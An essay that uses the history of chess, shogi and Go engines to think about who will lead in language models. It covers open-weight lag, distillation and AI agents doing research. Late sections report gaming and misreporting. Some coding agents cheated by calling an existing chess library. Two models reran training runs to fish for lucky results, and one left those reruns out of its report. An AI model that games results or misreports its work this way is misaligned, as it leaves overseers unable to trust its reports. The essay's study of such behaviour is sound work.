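The next big advance in chess engines after 2018 came from shogi programmers, which a forecaster that year would probably not have predicted. Because the history of game programs is known, people can test simple forecasting rules on it before applying them to AI in general.

### Three rules on seven dates

Three common-sense rules for predicting a leader are:

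- **Compute:** the developer with the largest compute budget leads.
- **Incumbency:** whoever led a year ago still leads.
- **Openness:** the most open developer leads.

The table shows their scores on seven years in which chess, shogi or Go had an important result. The list of years is short and hand-picked.

| Year | Leader | Largest compute budget? | Led a year earlier? | Most open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
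| 1997 | Deep Blue (chess) | yes | yes | no |
| 2006 | Bonanza (shogi) | no | no | no |
| 2009 | Rybka (chess) | unclear | yes | no |
| 2016 | AlphaGo (Go) | yes | no | no |
| 2019 | Lc0 (chess) | no | no | yes |
| 2020 | Stockfish with NNUE (chess) | unclear | no | yes |
| 2025 | Stockfish (chess) | probably | yes | yes |

Each rule holds in about three of seven cases, and Bonanza, which a chemist wrote in his free time and ran on a laptop, is an exception to all of them.

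The compute rule works best for the two matches in which a large company set out to beat a human champion. It fails in 2019 because Google, which had far more compute than Lc0's volunteers, was no longer competing in chess and had other uses for its chips. A budget shows only what a developer could do. It is unclear whether the rule holds for 2020, because Stockfish had Fishtest's donated computers behind it, but anyone with a good PC could train the kind of network that put it ahead.

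Even in 1997, compute was decisive only because of what programmers knew at the time. For *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) ran his own adaptation of Stockfish on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a desktop processor from 1995. He estimated its rating at 3300, give or take 87 points, while Kasparov's was just under 2800. IBM had spent several million dollars on Deep Blue. With today's software, an ordinary PC would have been enough to beat Kasparov, but nobody had that software in 1997, and developing it later took a great deal of compute.

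The incumbency rule scores badly partly because the years chosen tend to be ones when the lead changed. In chess, Stockfish has won all but two of the TCEC seasons since early 2018, so predicting a repeat winner would usually have been correct. In shogi, that prediction would rarely have been correct, since the champion kept the title in only two of the 19 championships from 2006 to 2024. Short tournaments leave a lot to luck, but published libraries also helped newcomers.

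The openness rule is wrong in the first four years and right in the last three, so a forecaster who checked it in 2016 would have dropped it just before it started to work. It also can't predict which of several open projects will win. In 2019, for example, Lc0 and Stockfish were both open source.

Other choices would change the scores. If shogi rather than chess represented 2009, the leader would be GPS Shogi, whose team published its code and took the title from Gekisashi. The incumbency rule would lose a point and the openness rule would probably gain one.

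### What helped outsiders

The circumstances in which hobbyists and volunteers overtook better-funded rivals are more useful than the rules. Four conditions helped them: an objective score that was cheap to obtain, a low cost per trial, published methods, and little money to be made from secrecy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, only partly meet these conditions.

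**Scoring.** A chess game has an undisputed result, but language models have no equivalent, so developers compare them on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions. The choice of benchmark greatly affects the comparison. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service. The downloadable models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain some of the difference.

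A trial in AI research can take far more compute than one in chess. One of Fishtest's fast games usually takes less than a minute. The research group Epoch AI recently gave each of two AI systems 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to look for a better training method, about a quarter of the compute in KataGo's first training run. Training a leading model takes far more. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, which was famous for its low cost. That is about 320 GPU-years, more than 200 times KataGo's first run, and on faster chips.

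Volunteers also cannot divide up this work as easily as they did self-play games in Go, because the machines training a language model must keep exchanging updates to a shared set of weights. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 144 gigabytes, which takes more than three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Distributed projects reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. One such project trained Covenant-72B, a model of that size (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*), so training outside a single data centre is possible, though still much harder than it was for Leela Zero.

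**Published methods.** DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero well enough for Facebook to rebuild it in under seven months. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish much more.

Komodo, a closed chess engine, had to compete with a free program of about the same strength. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues put the annual revenue rate of Anthropic, which also keeps its models closed, at more than $65 billion. They also thought that two downloadable models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had produced this revenue, which would put pressure on Anthropic's prices. But a company earning so much has a strong reason to keep its methods secret,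 and the money to stay ahead.

### Who leads in language models

Companies lead in AI by a wide margin. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from about a tenth in 2010 to nearly all of them by 2021. The strongest downloadable models also come from companies, including Z.ai and Moonshot. These models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained weights but not necessarily the training data or code. Stockfish's users get the weights, training data and code, and can help decide what goes into the next version.

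Estimates of the open-weight lag differ by task and by method:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | index of general capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | the same index | 4 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute, August 2026 | cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |

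The British figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap in 2026 was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These lags are short compared with those in games, where rivals took from about six months to more than two years to adopt the ideas traced earlier. But rivals who learn a great deal from a leader that keeps improving will stay close behind and may never take the lead. Open chess programs eventually overtook closed ones, but the lag figures don't show that open-weight models are about to do the same.

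### From a speed contest to a trillion weights

Ideas can still come from outside the largest companies when a smaller problem meets the same conditions as chess. The nanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Entrants are ranked by time, a run takes minutes, and they publish their code.

The contest produced Muon, an optimizer, which is the part of a training program that determines how the weights change after each batch of examples. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* dates Muon to October 2024 and reports that it cut the training time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, was Muon's main developer.

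An ordinary update tends to change a layer of the network strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon evens out these strengths, so that the layer also learns in the weak directions. Calculating each strength separately would be slow. Muon instead uses a procedure called the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only the matrix multiplications that graphics processors do quickly. In its simplest form, each round changes every strength *s* to

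1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³

Suppose the update has a strong direction of 0.9 and a weak one of 0.2. After two rounds the strong one is above 0.999. The weak one rises to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995 over six rounds, at which point the two are almost equal. Muon uses a tuned version of this formula that raises the weak directions faster.

The idea for Muon came from a public contest, and its gains on small models might have disappeared on large ones. Moonshot paid to test and adjust it on larger models, then used a version of it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. At that size, the researchers also had to stop some of the network's internal scores from growing too large during training.

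Work on some questions can't begin in a contest like this. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with up to 16 billion weights, to learn how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. It found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. One small model couldn't have settled the question, which was how the best division changes with scale. DeepMind published the result, so other developers could use it without repeating the 400 runs.

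### Learning from a stronger model

Language model developers often train one model on another's answers, much as Stockfish learns from Lc0's scores. This is called distillation. In chess it began as a friendly collaboration, but by 2026 the distillation of language models had become a subject of dispute between governments.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In an early example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each expensive answer could then be reused in many training runs.

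Other cases were larger and less open. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had reported on three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and attributed to them more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts (Toner, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all regard such use as a breach of their terms of service. Just Security describes the campaigns as relying on fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of the companies' defences.

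Distillation itself isn't illegal. The main difference from chess is permission. Lc0's volunteers shared their data freely and sold nothing, so they lost no income when Stockfish used it to become stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and their terms restrict customers from using the answers to build competitors. The closest parallel in chess is probably the ChessBase lawsuit, which was also about using people's work on terms they had not agreed to.

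Predictions about who will lead in AI depend partly on how much of China's recent progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* reports that the US administration has claimed Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between the release of American and Chinese models. Distillation can also be quick, so a short interval is consistent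 with either account. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation campaign adds.

If Washington is right, Chinese developers depend on the American companies they are chasing and would find it hard to overtake them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Stockfish avoided this problem because it searched much faster than Lc0. A model that learns from a stronger one needs an advantage of its own to overtake it.

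### AI agents as engine programmers

Language models can now write chess engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes 34 engines that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in 17 programming languages. Coding agents are language models that can edit files, run programs and react to the results. Acher gave them no chess knowledge, but they still used alpha-beta search, transposition tables and other standard techniques. A first version in a common language cost roughly $2 to $30.

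The best engines reached 1900 to 2100 Elo, far below the leading programs. The agents also overestimated the strength of their own engines by 200 to 1,100 points, because they played too few games and played them too fast for the search to work reliably. Agents use these estimates to decide when to stop, so they tend to stop too early. A few agents cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing the engine.

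An agent with a person testing its work can do much better. Hogarth (2026), in *Sable 1.6*, announced an engine that Anthropic's Claude had written under his direction in about a week. Hogarth trained its NNUE network on his own PC, using games the engine played against itself. He said that the model had suggested most of the technical choices, while he set the goals, ran the tests and rejected changes that didn't help. In 100 games against an engine rated about 3000, Sable scored 70 percent, which implies a rating of about 3150. Three other matches suggested a rating of around 3200. That is Hogarth's own estimate, and it is nearly 600 points below the top of CCRL's blitz list. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that Stockfish would score about 97 points out of 100 against Sable.

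Engine developers disagreed about whether this was worth doing. One wrote in the same thread that computer chess was "doomed". Jost Triller suggested that rating lists should prefer another engine, Sable, which a person had spent weeks writing. In *YATT* (Matovic), a forum member calls the present the "Centaur phase" of programming, in which people and AI work together, and asks how long it will last.

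Improving Stockfish is a harder test, since its developers have already tried thousands of ideas. Triller had a language model write about 500 candidate changes and reported the results in the forum thread *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?*. His scripts sent the changes to OpenBench for testing, and he submitted the successful ones to Fishtest by hand. By late July 2025, three had passed the fast test. In early August one also passed the slower test, after 321,012 games. The modified engine won 82,891 and lost 81,995, a gain of about one Elo point.

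That is one success in roughly 500 attempts, against about one in 65 for the human-led work on Stockfish 15. The numbers are too small for a precise comparison, and models have improved greatly since. Triller conceded that the method was trial and error but said that people work the same way, "just with a better success ratio". A low success ratio matters less when ideas take little effort to generate, but somebody still has to supply the computers to test them.

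### Can AI invent a training method?

A new training method is a larger step than a one-point change to Stockfish. In October 2026 Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported Epoch AI's test of whether models could find one:

1. Epoch AI chose a recent method that people had invented, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.
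2. It gave the task to two models that had not seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and cut off their internet access.
3. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a method that would beat a strong existing one.
4. The researchers compared the improvement with the one that SDPO had achieved.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training, which reduces the figure to 15 percent. Even this seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 did not improve on the existing method.

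Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fishtest limits the retesting of an idea, which guards against the same problem. Sol left the reruns out of its report, so a person had to check the work.

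Newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO did better but still did not match it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest, partially reconstructing the method without crediting SDPO. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to rebuild the method after several experiments failed. These models had difficulty carrying out an idea even when they did not have to invent it.

AI does better on problems with a quick, clear score. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that an AI system made a piece of graphics processor code for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, over 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the system used much the same strategy as the best people but carried it out better. Agents run by Prime Intellect on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun improved on a well-tuned starting point but found no fundamentally new method. *Fable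 is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that, in a similar contest for image recognition, two earlier models mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable built on a stronger solution and took the record.

People working with AI are also getting faster. The evaluation organisation METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with only one task, and that task had a clear score.

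The history of games is no guide to what happens when such gains accumulate. Stockfish cannot write code, so being ahead in chess never made its developers better programmers. A company with the best language model can use it to build the next one, which could make the incumbency rule more reliable in AI than it was in games. The advantage is largest while the company keeps the model to itself, because once it sells access, rivals can use the model too, as Hogarth did to write a chess engine.
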